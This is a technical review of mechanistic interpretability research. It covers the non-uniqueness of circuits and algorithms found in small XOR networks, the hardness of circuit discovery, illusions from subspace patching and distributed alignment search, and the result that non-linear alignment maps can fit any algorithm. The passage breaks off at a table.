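| A | B | A ∨ B | ¬(A ∧ B) | First formula | A ∧ ¬B | ¬A ∧ B | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas give the same output on every row but reach it through different intermediate steps. In the first formula, both intermediate variables are 1 on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two inputs can't be told apart after the first step. In the second, each of these inputs sets a different variable to 1. An experiment inside the network may not rule out either formula, because activations are continuous and each layer has several neurons. One group of neurons can follow the steps of the first formula while another group, or the same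 group read differently, follows the second.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues used a strategy they call "where-then-what", which locates circuits before interpreting them. They listed every circuit (any subset of the neurons and connections), ran each one on the XOR data with the rest of the network deleted, and counted it as perfect if it made no errors. They then went through each perfect circuit layer by layer, looking for a cut-off on each neuron's activation that made the neuron match a logic gate applied to the neurons before it. Where several gates matched, they followed up each one. A complete set of gates for a circuit is one interpretation of it.

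"What-then-where", the strategy behind DAS, starts with the algorithm. The researchers assigned an algorithm's variables to groups of neurons in every possible way and kept the assignments with a perfect IIA, meaning that swapping a variable between two inputs always produced the output expected from the algorithm. They counted only "minimal" mappings to avoid counting nested ones twice.

Both formulas had perfect mappings in the same network, for a total of 159. The circuit search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 altogether. Under both strategies, neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

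They then trained many more networks, each on a single logic gate, with hidden layers of two to five neurons:

| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of explanations, two neurons per layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median number of explanations, five neurons per layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |
| Networks with exactly one explanation | None | Under 2% |

The medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds, because the researchers had time to test only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

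Longer training helped only a little. Adding noise to the training inputs roughly halved the number of perfect circuits, from 52 to 29 on average, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, with no further significant drop beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decrease because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity. In similar experiments, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports many more equivalent circuits in wider networks and more redundancy on simpler tasks. It found only a weak connection between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity. The trends for width and task complexity have opposite implications for a language model, which is far wider than these networks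 but also performs far more tasks.

### How many of the explanations really differ

Some of the explanations in these totals are nearly the same. Méloux and colleagues removed the most obvious duplicates, such as interpretations that differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1. But many near-duplicates remain in the full lists they published for a second XOR network.

The paper lists 24 interpretations of one circuit in that network, four for each of six sets of cut-offs. Interpretations with the same cut-offs give each neuron the same truth value on any given input and differ only in the names of the gates. For example, one neuron represents "not both" and another "neither". Whenever "neither" is 1, "not both" is 1 too, so a later neuron that computes the OR of the two behaves exactly like one that copies "not both". The paper counts these as two explanations.

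The algorithm-first list has a similar problem. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted this network, with 12 mappings in total. The four formulas form two pairs that differ only in their labels, so that a neuron labelled "not both" in one formula is labelled "both" in the other. Counting each pair once leaves six mappings. Those six still differ in location, because either of two neurons can serve as "at least one". The two formulas in the truth table are also not relabelled versions of each other, although both fitted the first network perfectly. So the totals are inflated, perhaps badly, but removing the duplicates still leaves more than one explanation.

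The free choice of cut-offs is a more serious weakness. In the circuit with 24 interpretations, one neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when only one is, and highest when neither is. The neuron means "not both" if the cut-off is −0.003 and "neither" if it is 0.321. Because the researchers allowed only two-valued gates, either reading discards a distinction between the three levels that the network may be using. An intervention could test the "neither" reading: if it is right, swapping the neuron's activation between a run on (0, 1) and a run on (1, 1) should not change the output. The circuit-first strategy includes no such test, as it only checks that activations match gate values. This objection weakens the figure of 45,500 much more than the figure of 159, because the 159 mappings had to pass interventions.

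Deleting the rest of the network raises the same doubts as zero ablation in GPT-2 small. A circuit that works alone may contribute nothing when the whole network is running. The test also accepts a smaller perfect circuit with an added neuron that makes no difference, so some of the 85 circuits probably contain others. Méloux and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They suggest a better criterion, closer to the full theory of causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for every state of the network and give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. They did not repeat the count under that criterion, so it is unknown how many of the circuits would meet it. The algorithm-first results are again less open to these doubts, since a swap leaves the other neurons running.

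To meet the objection that their networks were too small, they trained a larger one to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 neurons, and one output. They separated the last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits in them. Each can be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers, including those layers left whole, so the full network has at least 3,209. This shows that the ambiguity in the last layers remains even when a large network precedes them. But the part they searched was about as small as the XOR network, so the experiment does not show what happens inside wide layers.

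### Several circuits in a language model

Davies and Khakzar had already warned in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) that different ways of doing the analysis can produce different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model. They called this a "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime, and considered it perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. Several studies from 2026 tested the extent of this effect.

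In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The tokens came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixture. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each model, 75 in total. Their search algorithm, ACDC, tests one edge at a time and removes it if the output barely changes without it.

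The circuits for rare tokens looked different from those for common tokens and were larger. But edges found in only one frequency band also improved performance in the others, so different lists of edges are not enough to show that the model handles rare words by a separate mechanism. In every model except the smallest, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also returned different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm samples from an equivalence class of circuits that do the same job, though part of the difference between repeated searches may be sampling noise. To check their method, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the method detected the difference.

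This result is less alarming than the one for XOR, because the researchers found no reliable evidence that the computation varied along with the circuits, whereas the XOR network fitted two different algorithms. They also explain how earlier studies could have missed the variation in circuits. Many evaluations keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, instead of only the edges the search selected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so most of the score could come from edges outside the circuit.

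*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies the same question in individual neurons of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In one experiment, zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so the objection about deleting the rest of the network matters in practice.

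*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd. This task extends XOR to longer sequences. All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units in each network for which swapping activations between two inputs worked more than 90% of the time. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. So a circuit found in one network may not match the circuit in another with the same behaviour, even when each has only one circuit.

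### Why nobody can make the full list for a large model

With $n$ neurons there are $2^n$ subsets to test. The same study scored all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, but the model's 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. A clever algorithm might avoid most of these tests, and *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) investigates when that is possible.

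A circuit $C$ of a multilayer perceptron $M$ is sufficient for an input $x$ if $C(x) = M(x)$ when $C$ runs alone. A local question concerns known inputs, and a global question concerns every possible input.

| Problem | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
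| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot lose | Polynomial time | Open |
| Decide whether the behaviour survives the loss of any $k$ neurons from a set $H$ | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, in this case by running the circuit once. But no known method always finds an answer in time that grows only as a power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The global version is probably harder still, because even checking a circuit means ruling out an error on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference in difficulty helps explain why circuits that pass tests on a dataset so often fail elsewhere. Finding a circuit remains hard even if the network is shallower or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

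The problem in the third row is easy because removing neurons one by one, in any order, until the output changes solves it. The circuit just before the change is sufficient and needs the last neuron removed, though many of its other neurons may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues call this kind of circuit quasi-minimal. They argue that greedy methods such as ACDC are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problems. Removing neurons in a different order can lead to a different circuit, which fits the variation in the Pythia experiments.

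These are worst-case results, so they don't prove that the search is hard in any particular trained model. General-purpose solvers often handle large NP-complete problems well. Trained networks may also have some structure that makes circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The proofs concern neurons in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), so they apply to transformers only when the search covers the neurons of their MLP layers.

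Hardness is a separate problem from non-uniqueness, since a network could have a single circuit that is very hard to find or thousands that are easy to find. The counting result connects the two, because there is no efficient general way to learn even the size of an equivalence class, which makes it hard to report the whole class. The experiment with 14 heads suggests a partial remedy, which is to choose a small set of components and test every combination within it, though this misses any alternative outside the set. For the last row of the table, Adolfi and colleagues prove that the computation time grows steeply only with the size of $H$.

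### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether having several explanations is a problem. Sometimes explanations coexist because they answer different questions or describe a system at different levels of detail, which philosophers of science call explanatory pluralism. This doesn't apply to the XOR results, because the study held the question and the type of simplification fixed and still found incompatible answers. Méloux and colleagues also mention Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. This comparison fits the relabelled XOR formulas better than the pair in the truth table. Physicists can translate one form of mechanics into the other, but no relabelling turns a variable that treats (0, 1) and (1, 0) alike into one that separates them.

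Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is therefore a well-defined quantity. Even if they are right, different explanations can fit equally well. The 159 mappings all have perfect IIA, so choosing among them requires another criterion. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity, the obvious candidate, did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

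On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network, so it doesn't matter if other explanations work equally well. Méloux and colleagues accept this view for prediction and control, but not for understanding. Even for control, explanations with equally perfect scores can differ in usefulness. Suppose someone wants the XOR network to answer 0 on (1, 0) and to stay correct on the other three inputs. With the second formula, they can hold the variable $A \land \lnot B$ at 0, and its perfect IIA is evidence that the edit will work. The first formula doesn't allow such an edit, because holding either of its variables at 0 makes the answer 0 on every input, and holding either at 1 leaves the answer on (1, 0) unchanged.

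## When patching a subspace activates a pathway the model does not use

The rival explanations of the XOR network all described computations it might perform on ordinary inputs. A swap can also produce the predicted answer through a pathway the model does not use on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when researchers swap only a subspace of an activation, as in DAS.

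### A disconnected direction and a dormant one

Their toy network takes a number $x$, stores it as the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs the third coordinate plus twice the second, so the output always equals $x$. This value comes from the third coordinate. The first also holds $x$ but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is 0 on every input.

Let the base be $x = -1$ and the source $x = 1$, and swap the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

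1. The base activation is (−1, 0, −1), which gives the output −1. The source activation is (1, 0, 1).
2. The component along $v$ is $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for the base and $1/\sqrt{2}$ for the source.
3. The swap adds the difference, $\sqrt{2}$, times $v$, which is (1, 1, 0).
4. The patched activation is (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1.

The output is now the source's, although the third coordinate still has its base value. The first coordinate supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the second turned that difference into a change of output. Neither can do this alone:

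| Swapped | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Third coordinate | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction $v$ | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. They expected to find such pairs in the activations of an MLP's neurons. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons, and its second matrix maps their activations to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore have no effect on later computation.

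Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" in the toy network depend on the choice of coordinates. The same activations can be measured along three perpendicular directions: $v$, $(1, -1, 2)/\sqrt{6}$ and $(-1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$. The second direction is disconnected because it has no effect on the output, and the third is dormant because it is 0 on every input, so $v$ now carries the signal. The original third coordinate is now a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. They argue that in a transformer, such a relabelling would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

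### Name position and factual recall

The first real test used the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The variable was the position of the repeated name, which the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer, both at the last token. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP did not contribute significantly. The third direction, which needed no training, was the gradient of the name movers' attention to one name over the other. Each patch came from the same sentence with the first two names swapped, so a successful patch should make the model give the wrong name.

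| Swapped | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name given |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |

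A fall of more than 100% means the model favors the wrong name on average, and a negative fall means it favors the right name more strongly than before. The first and third rows show the clearest sign of trouble. Swapping the whole activation transfers everything the MLP computed on the other prompt. If the layer passed on the position of the name, this swap should move the answer in the same direction as swapping the learned part did, but it moved the answer slightly the other way.

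The result was different in the residual stream. No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that the name movers' attention does not read, and most of the effect remained. The learned direction was also similar to the gradient direction (cosine 0.78, against about 0.03 for random vectors). They concluded that the learned direction does represent the position.

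All the tests used names, objects and templates that were absent from training, so overfitting is an unlikely cause of the MLP result. Replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices yielded a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect evidently doesn't require anything the MLP has learned.

The second test was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction along which patching from a prompt about the Colosseum would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Such patches often succeeded, but removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP activation barely changed the logits. They linked this to ROME, which edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP matrix. Across a range of layers, ROME's edits were approximately equivalent to an intervention on one direction, and these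 interventions also lost nearly all their effect without the disconnected part. This could explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that do not seem to store them.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Nothing in training makes the directions along which activations vary match the directions that later layers read, so they expect even a faithful representation to have a disconnected part.

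They applied the removal test to the toy network's third coordinate, which everyone accepts as faithful, and the test appears to reject it. Removing the coordinate's disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder keeps only 20% of the effect, so in the example above the output would rise from −1 to −0.6 instead of to 1.

The 20% depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues swap along the direction that the vector spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length 1, and the output then rises to 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the calculation doesn't support this. They have a point about the toy network, though. The direction $v$ also passes the rescaled test, because a network with a single output depends on only one direction, and every direction that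 affects the output reduces to that one. The test is more informative for an MLP, where the output depends on up to 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also criticised the experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. They distrust the logit measure because if an answer's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would drop by about 50% without changing the model's answer. The warning is fair, but the average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so halving it is a large change. Makelov and colleagues had also argued that several components share the signal, and that three components with an effect this size would together flip the answer. The criticism of the factual recall experiments is stronger. DAS learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, with no other facts to test it on, so the direction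 only had to fit the rule "return the source's answer".

Both groups conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. In their own run on the indirect object task, Wu and colleagues reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They also accept that directions like $v$ will be common. The groups disagree about what a successful swap is evidence for. Wu and colleagues judge an algorithm by how well it predicts and controls the network under interventions, and they take a successful swap to reveal a fact about the network. Makelov and colleagues want to know which pathway the network takes on ordinary prompts. Someone who only wants to control the toy network can use $v$ as reliably as the third coordinate. The −8% matters for a claim that the layer 8 MLP passes on name position, and the argument about disconnected parts does not affect it, because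 that figure involves no decomposition.

### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turned the comparison with the whole activation into a general check. (The 46.7% and −8% they quote match the original table.) Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and $w$ the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. If one ignores higher-order terms, swapping along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by

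$$e(d) = (w^{\top} d)(d^{\top} \Delta)$$

For any full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w^{\top}\Delta$, the effect of swapping everything. So one direction can exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. For a single pair of inputs, the largest possible effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w^{\top}\Delta + \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \Delta \rVert\big)$$

and the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ achieves it. In the toy network, $\Delta = (2, 0, 2)$ and $w = (0, 2, 1)$. Swapping everything changes the output by 2, but the best direction changes it by 4.16, from −1 to 3.16.

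A training objective that always rewards a larger effect pulls the search towards that maximum. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS, does much the same until the model is nearly certain of the new answer. A squared error with a particular effect as its target does not pull the search there, and neither do methods that ignore the effect, such as taking the difference between two classes' average activations.

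Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started with the last state before the output, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. They call this effect $T$. Patching some direction reliably had an effect larger than $T$ in 1,124 combinations of task and model, and the direction found by DAS with cross-entropy did so in 1,096 of them. The median effect of DAS was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. When they started from the same random directions but minimized the squared difference between the effect and $T$, the result was a median of 3% away from $T$, so changing the loss was enough to remove most of the excess.

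A second feature that opposes the first could also lower the effect of the whole state. In the benchmark's number-agreement pairs, for example, the subject's noun changes along with its number. The researchers rebuilt those pairs so that only the number changed, and DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 cases.

They then compared DAS with whole-state patching at each layer of six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations tested, each a region of the sentence at one layer. In one film review, swapping the whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer by 0.09 $T$ on average, while swapping along the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 $T$. Freezing all later attention patterns removed 89% of the DAS effect, so most of that effect came from making later heads attend to the verb differently.

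At 4,300 locations, DAS had a significant effect where whole-state patching had none, even when the researchers swapped a second region along with the first. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 $T$. They recommend three steps for reporting a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place, alone or with one other region, and give its uncertainty.
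2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to it, and attribute any excess to the direction that the objective chose.
3. If swapping the whole state has no positive effect, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses that place.

They also advise repeating the swap with attention frozen in every case.

Many published scores would need to be reinterpreted. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by how strongly their interventions change the output, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. However, comparing effect sizes cannot show which pathway produces the effect. In the toy network, patching $v$ has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation, so $v$ would pass, and a ratio near one does not rule out a dormant pathway. In GPT-2, the residual direction scores 140.7% and the whole residual stream 123.6%, yet Makelov's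 other tests support the direction, so a ratio somewhat above one does not prove that a dormant pathway is present. The third step gives the stronger warning, and it would have flagged the layer 8 MLP.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure that can occur even when both directions are connected and active. One direction separates inputs by some feature, such as the gender of a sentence's subject. Another controls an unrelated output, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can join the two so that the model appears to use the subject's gender to choose the verb's number.

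For example, suppose a model represents a noun with two numbers. The first, $g$, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The second, $n$, is −1 for both because both are singular, and the model outputs "are" only if $n$ is positive. Define new coordinates $z_1 = g$ and $z_2 = n - 1.5g$. The base input "man" has $z_1 = -1$ and $z_2 = 0.5$. Replacing $z_1$ with the value from "woman" and converting back gives $n = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2$, so the model outputs "are". A rotation cannot amplify the difference between the inputs, so swapping along even the best single direction raises $n$ only to 0, which is too low to produce "are".

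Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable invertible linear map exists under three conditions. The first direction must separate the two groups of inputs, with each group at least $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ from zero. Moving more than $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ from zero along the second must determine the output. And the groups must be compact enough:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}$$

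Here $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance between any activation and the steering threshold, $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the widest spread within a group along the separating direction, and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest value along the steering direction. The last condition prevents the amplified differences within a group from changing the output. A similar result can be proved for rotations under stricter conditions.

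They tested the gender example in Pythia-1B with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotated the activation, then applied an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. Swapping one of the resulting coordinates between prompts made the verb's number follow the gender of the other prompt's subject. Plain rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. The model could not match the algorithm perfectly, because swapping a coordinate between a prompt and itself changes nothing, and Pythia does not normally put "are" after "the woman".

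Nobody would seriously propose that algorithm, but the second task comes from the benchmark *MIB*. Rotations had failed to find the "carried 1" of addition in Llama-3.1-8B. With the more flexible map, swapping one coordinate in layer 20 between prompts with and without a carry changed the answer by 10, as the carry algorithm predicts.

To check whether this was the model's own carry variable, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answer changed. Prompts with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 only when activations moved along the perpendicular diagonal. The gender task showed the same pattern. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, however, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

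They then deleted the plane from Llama's activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random planes. The small loss agrees with the map of the plane, but it is not conclusive by itself because, as the researchers note, later components may have compensated. Llama may still have a carry variable in some other form.

### Activations that no input produces

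Swapping part of an activation can create a combination that the model never computes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that many common interventions do this, and distinguishes harmless departures from "pernicious" ones that activate hidden pathways. The toy network has one of each. Its inputs produce only activations of the form $(x, 0, x)$. Swapping the third coordinate gives (−1, 0, 1), which no input can produce, but this is harmless because nothing reads the first coordinate. Swapping along $v$ gives (0, 1, −1), and this departure produces the answer. The harmless activation is farther from the natural ones, at a distance of 1.41 against 1.22.

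The same study proposes a training loss that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. The loss worked in simple settings, but the researchers had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) made the problem testable by adding pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The added units were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching these units off after a successful intervention showed whether the intervention had depended on them.

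Distance from natural activations was a poor guide to whether a patch had succeeded through a planted pathway. A useful distance measure should score those successes higher than genuine ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures did so for only 21–46% of pairs containing one success of each kind, where guessing would give 50%. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change in activations alter the model's choice.

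Their own test instead forces each later MLP neuron into the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. When the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, 82–100% of the decision disappeared. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, this fell to 39–70% in the three larger models.

When the planted pathways were of the more visible kind, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on them. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual downstream activity reduced the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

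Experiments with planted pathways cannot measure how often such pathways occur naturally. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the usual kinds relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. When Liu and Chen also barred DAS from the direction it had first found and from the main direction of variation, it still succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, never relying heavily on such neurons. This suggests that the genuine signal extends over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement did rely on them. Without a planted answer to compare with, nobody can confirm that these successes used a pathway the model does not use. The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because the same test caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its normal range.

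## Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

The parasite features came from linear maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map, so a researcher could in principle use any invertible function to translate activations into an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under five assumptions, an invertible map can match any network to any algorithm for the same task with an IIA of 100%.

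The theorem is about the quantity that DAS tries to estimate. For a class of permitted maps $\mathcal{V}$, this is the best score that any map in the class achieves:

$$\mathrm{IIA}^*(\mathcal{V}) = \max_{\phi \in \mathcal{V}} \mathrm{IIA}(\phi)$$

Adding maps to the class can only raise this number. If the class contains every invertible function, the number is 100% for every algorithm that solves the task, so it can't be used to choose between them.

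### How the proof works

An alignment map $\phi$ turns an activation into a code of the same length. As in DAS, the experimenter swaps some coordinates of this code and then converts the code back into an activation.

A small network shows the idea of the proof. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, stores them unchanged as the activation $(x_1, x_2)$, and answers yes if their sum exceeds 1.5. So it says yes only when both inputs are 1. Now take a roundabout algorithm for the same task. It first computes $D$, which is true if the inputs differ, and then answers yes if $x_1$ is 1 and $D$ is false. The network has no step that checks whether the inputs differ, but the following map gives a perfect score:

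1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and give the activation for input $k$ the code $(k, k)$. Either coordinate now identifies the input. Let the first one play the role of $D$, which is true for 2 and 3.
2. Swap the first coordinate. With base (1, 0) and source (0, 0), the code becomes (1, 3). No ordinary input has this code, and it reveals both the base and the source, so one can work out the algorithm's answer. $D$ is false in the source and $x_1$ is 1 in the base, so the answer is yes.
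3. Let the inverse map send (1, 3) to any unused activation for which the network says yes, such as (1, 1.01).
4. Do the same for the other eleven mixed codes.

| Base | Source | Code after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Activation the map returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | Yes | (1, 1.01) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 3) | No | (1, 0.01) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 4) | No | (1, 0.02) |
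| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | No | (0, 1.01) |

The map in effect contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only reads them out. A linear map could not do this. In the first and third rows, the source differs from the base in the same way, with a first input of 0 instead of 1, so a linear map would change both activations by the same amount. But the sum has to rise by more than 0.5 in the first row and fall by more than 0.5 in the third.

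The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. It covers swaps of any value that the network produces on some input, including runs in which the experimenter has already made an earlier swap. Each assumption has a particular job:

| Assumption | In plain words | Use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could number the inputs, as one can with finite strings of text | There are always enough real numbers for the codes, and unused activations never run out |
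| No information lost | Different inputs have different activations at every layer | The code identifies the input, and so every variable of the algorithm |
| Every output reachable | At every layer, some activation makes each answer the clear winner | The map has somewhere to send each mixed code |
| Compatible ordering | The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own coordinate in the right order, with one to spare in every layer | The variables get separate coordinates, and the spare ones carry information forward |
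| The network solves the task | Network and algorithm agree on every ordinary input | Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel, and the network's own answer has to be right |

The third assumption guarantees only one suitable activation for each answer. But networks are continuous, so every activation in a small region around it gives the same answer, and there are infinitely many of these.

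Most of this is plausible for language models. The researchers prove that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights loses no information about its input if its activations are exact real numbers. Training could change that, and some models cannot produce certain tokens, but the researchers cite evidence that both assumptions nearly hold in practice.

### Three kinds of map on a small network

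The researchers first used the task from the original DAS experiments, in which a network sees two pairs of items and decides whether the items are equal in both pairs or in neither. Each item was a vector of four random numbers. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was almost always right.

They compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activation unchanged, so each variable has to occupy its own set of neurons. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network (RevNet), which splits the activation into two halves and repeatedly adds a learned function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same quantities in reverse order recovers the original activation exactly, so the map is invertible however complicated the learned functions are.

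With the linear map, the algorithm that compares both pairs and then compares the results fitted well in the early layers and much worse in the third. An algorithm that computes only the left comparison as a separate variable showed the same pattern. With the RevNet, both algorithms had near-perfect scores in every layer. A researcher who used only the linear map might have taken the difference between layers as evidence about where the network stores the comparisons.

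A third algorithm copies the first item into a variable and computes the answer from it in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50%, or chance, with all three maps. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of their RevNet. As evidence, they report that the RevNet reached over 99% on its training data with 1,000 examples, but no more than 55% with 1.28 million. They also found no two inputs with the same activation among 1.28 million, so the network seems to preserve the first item's identity, though only through small differences. In the third layer, the closest activations with the same two comparison results were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for those with different results.

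This explanation is reasonable, and it also limits what the experiments show. Fitting 1,000 examples is the kind of memorisation the proof describes. On new data, even the most powerful map in the main comparison failed completely to match one algorithm, so the scores of maps that people can train are not yet meaningless.

The most damaging result comes from a less prominent experiment in the study's appendix, because there the researchers chose the network's algorithm themselves. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ each say whether a certain pair of items is equal. Two algorithms for the same function are

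$$(p \land q) \lor (q \land r) \qquad\qquad q \land (p \lor r)$$

The first has the variables "$p$ and $q$" and "$q$ and $r$", and the second has "$q$" and "$p$ or $r$". The researchers trained one network to hold the variables of the first algorithm in its second layer and another to hold those of the second, then tested both algorithms on each. These are the approximate scores in that layer:

| Algorithm the network learned | Map | IIA for that algorithm | IIA for the other |
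|---|---|---|---|
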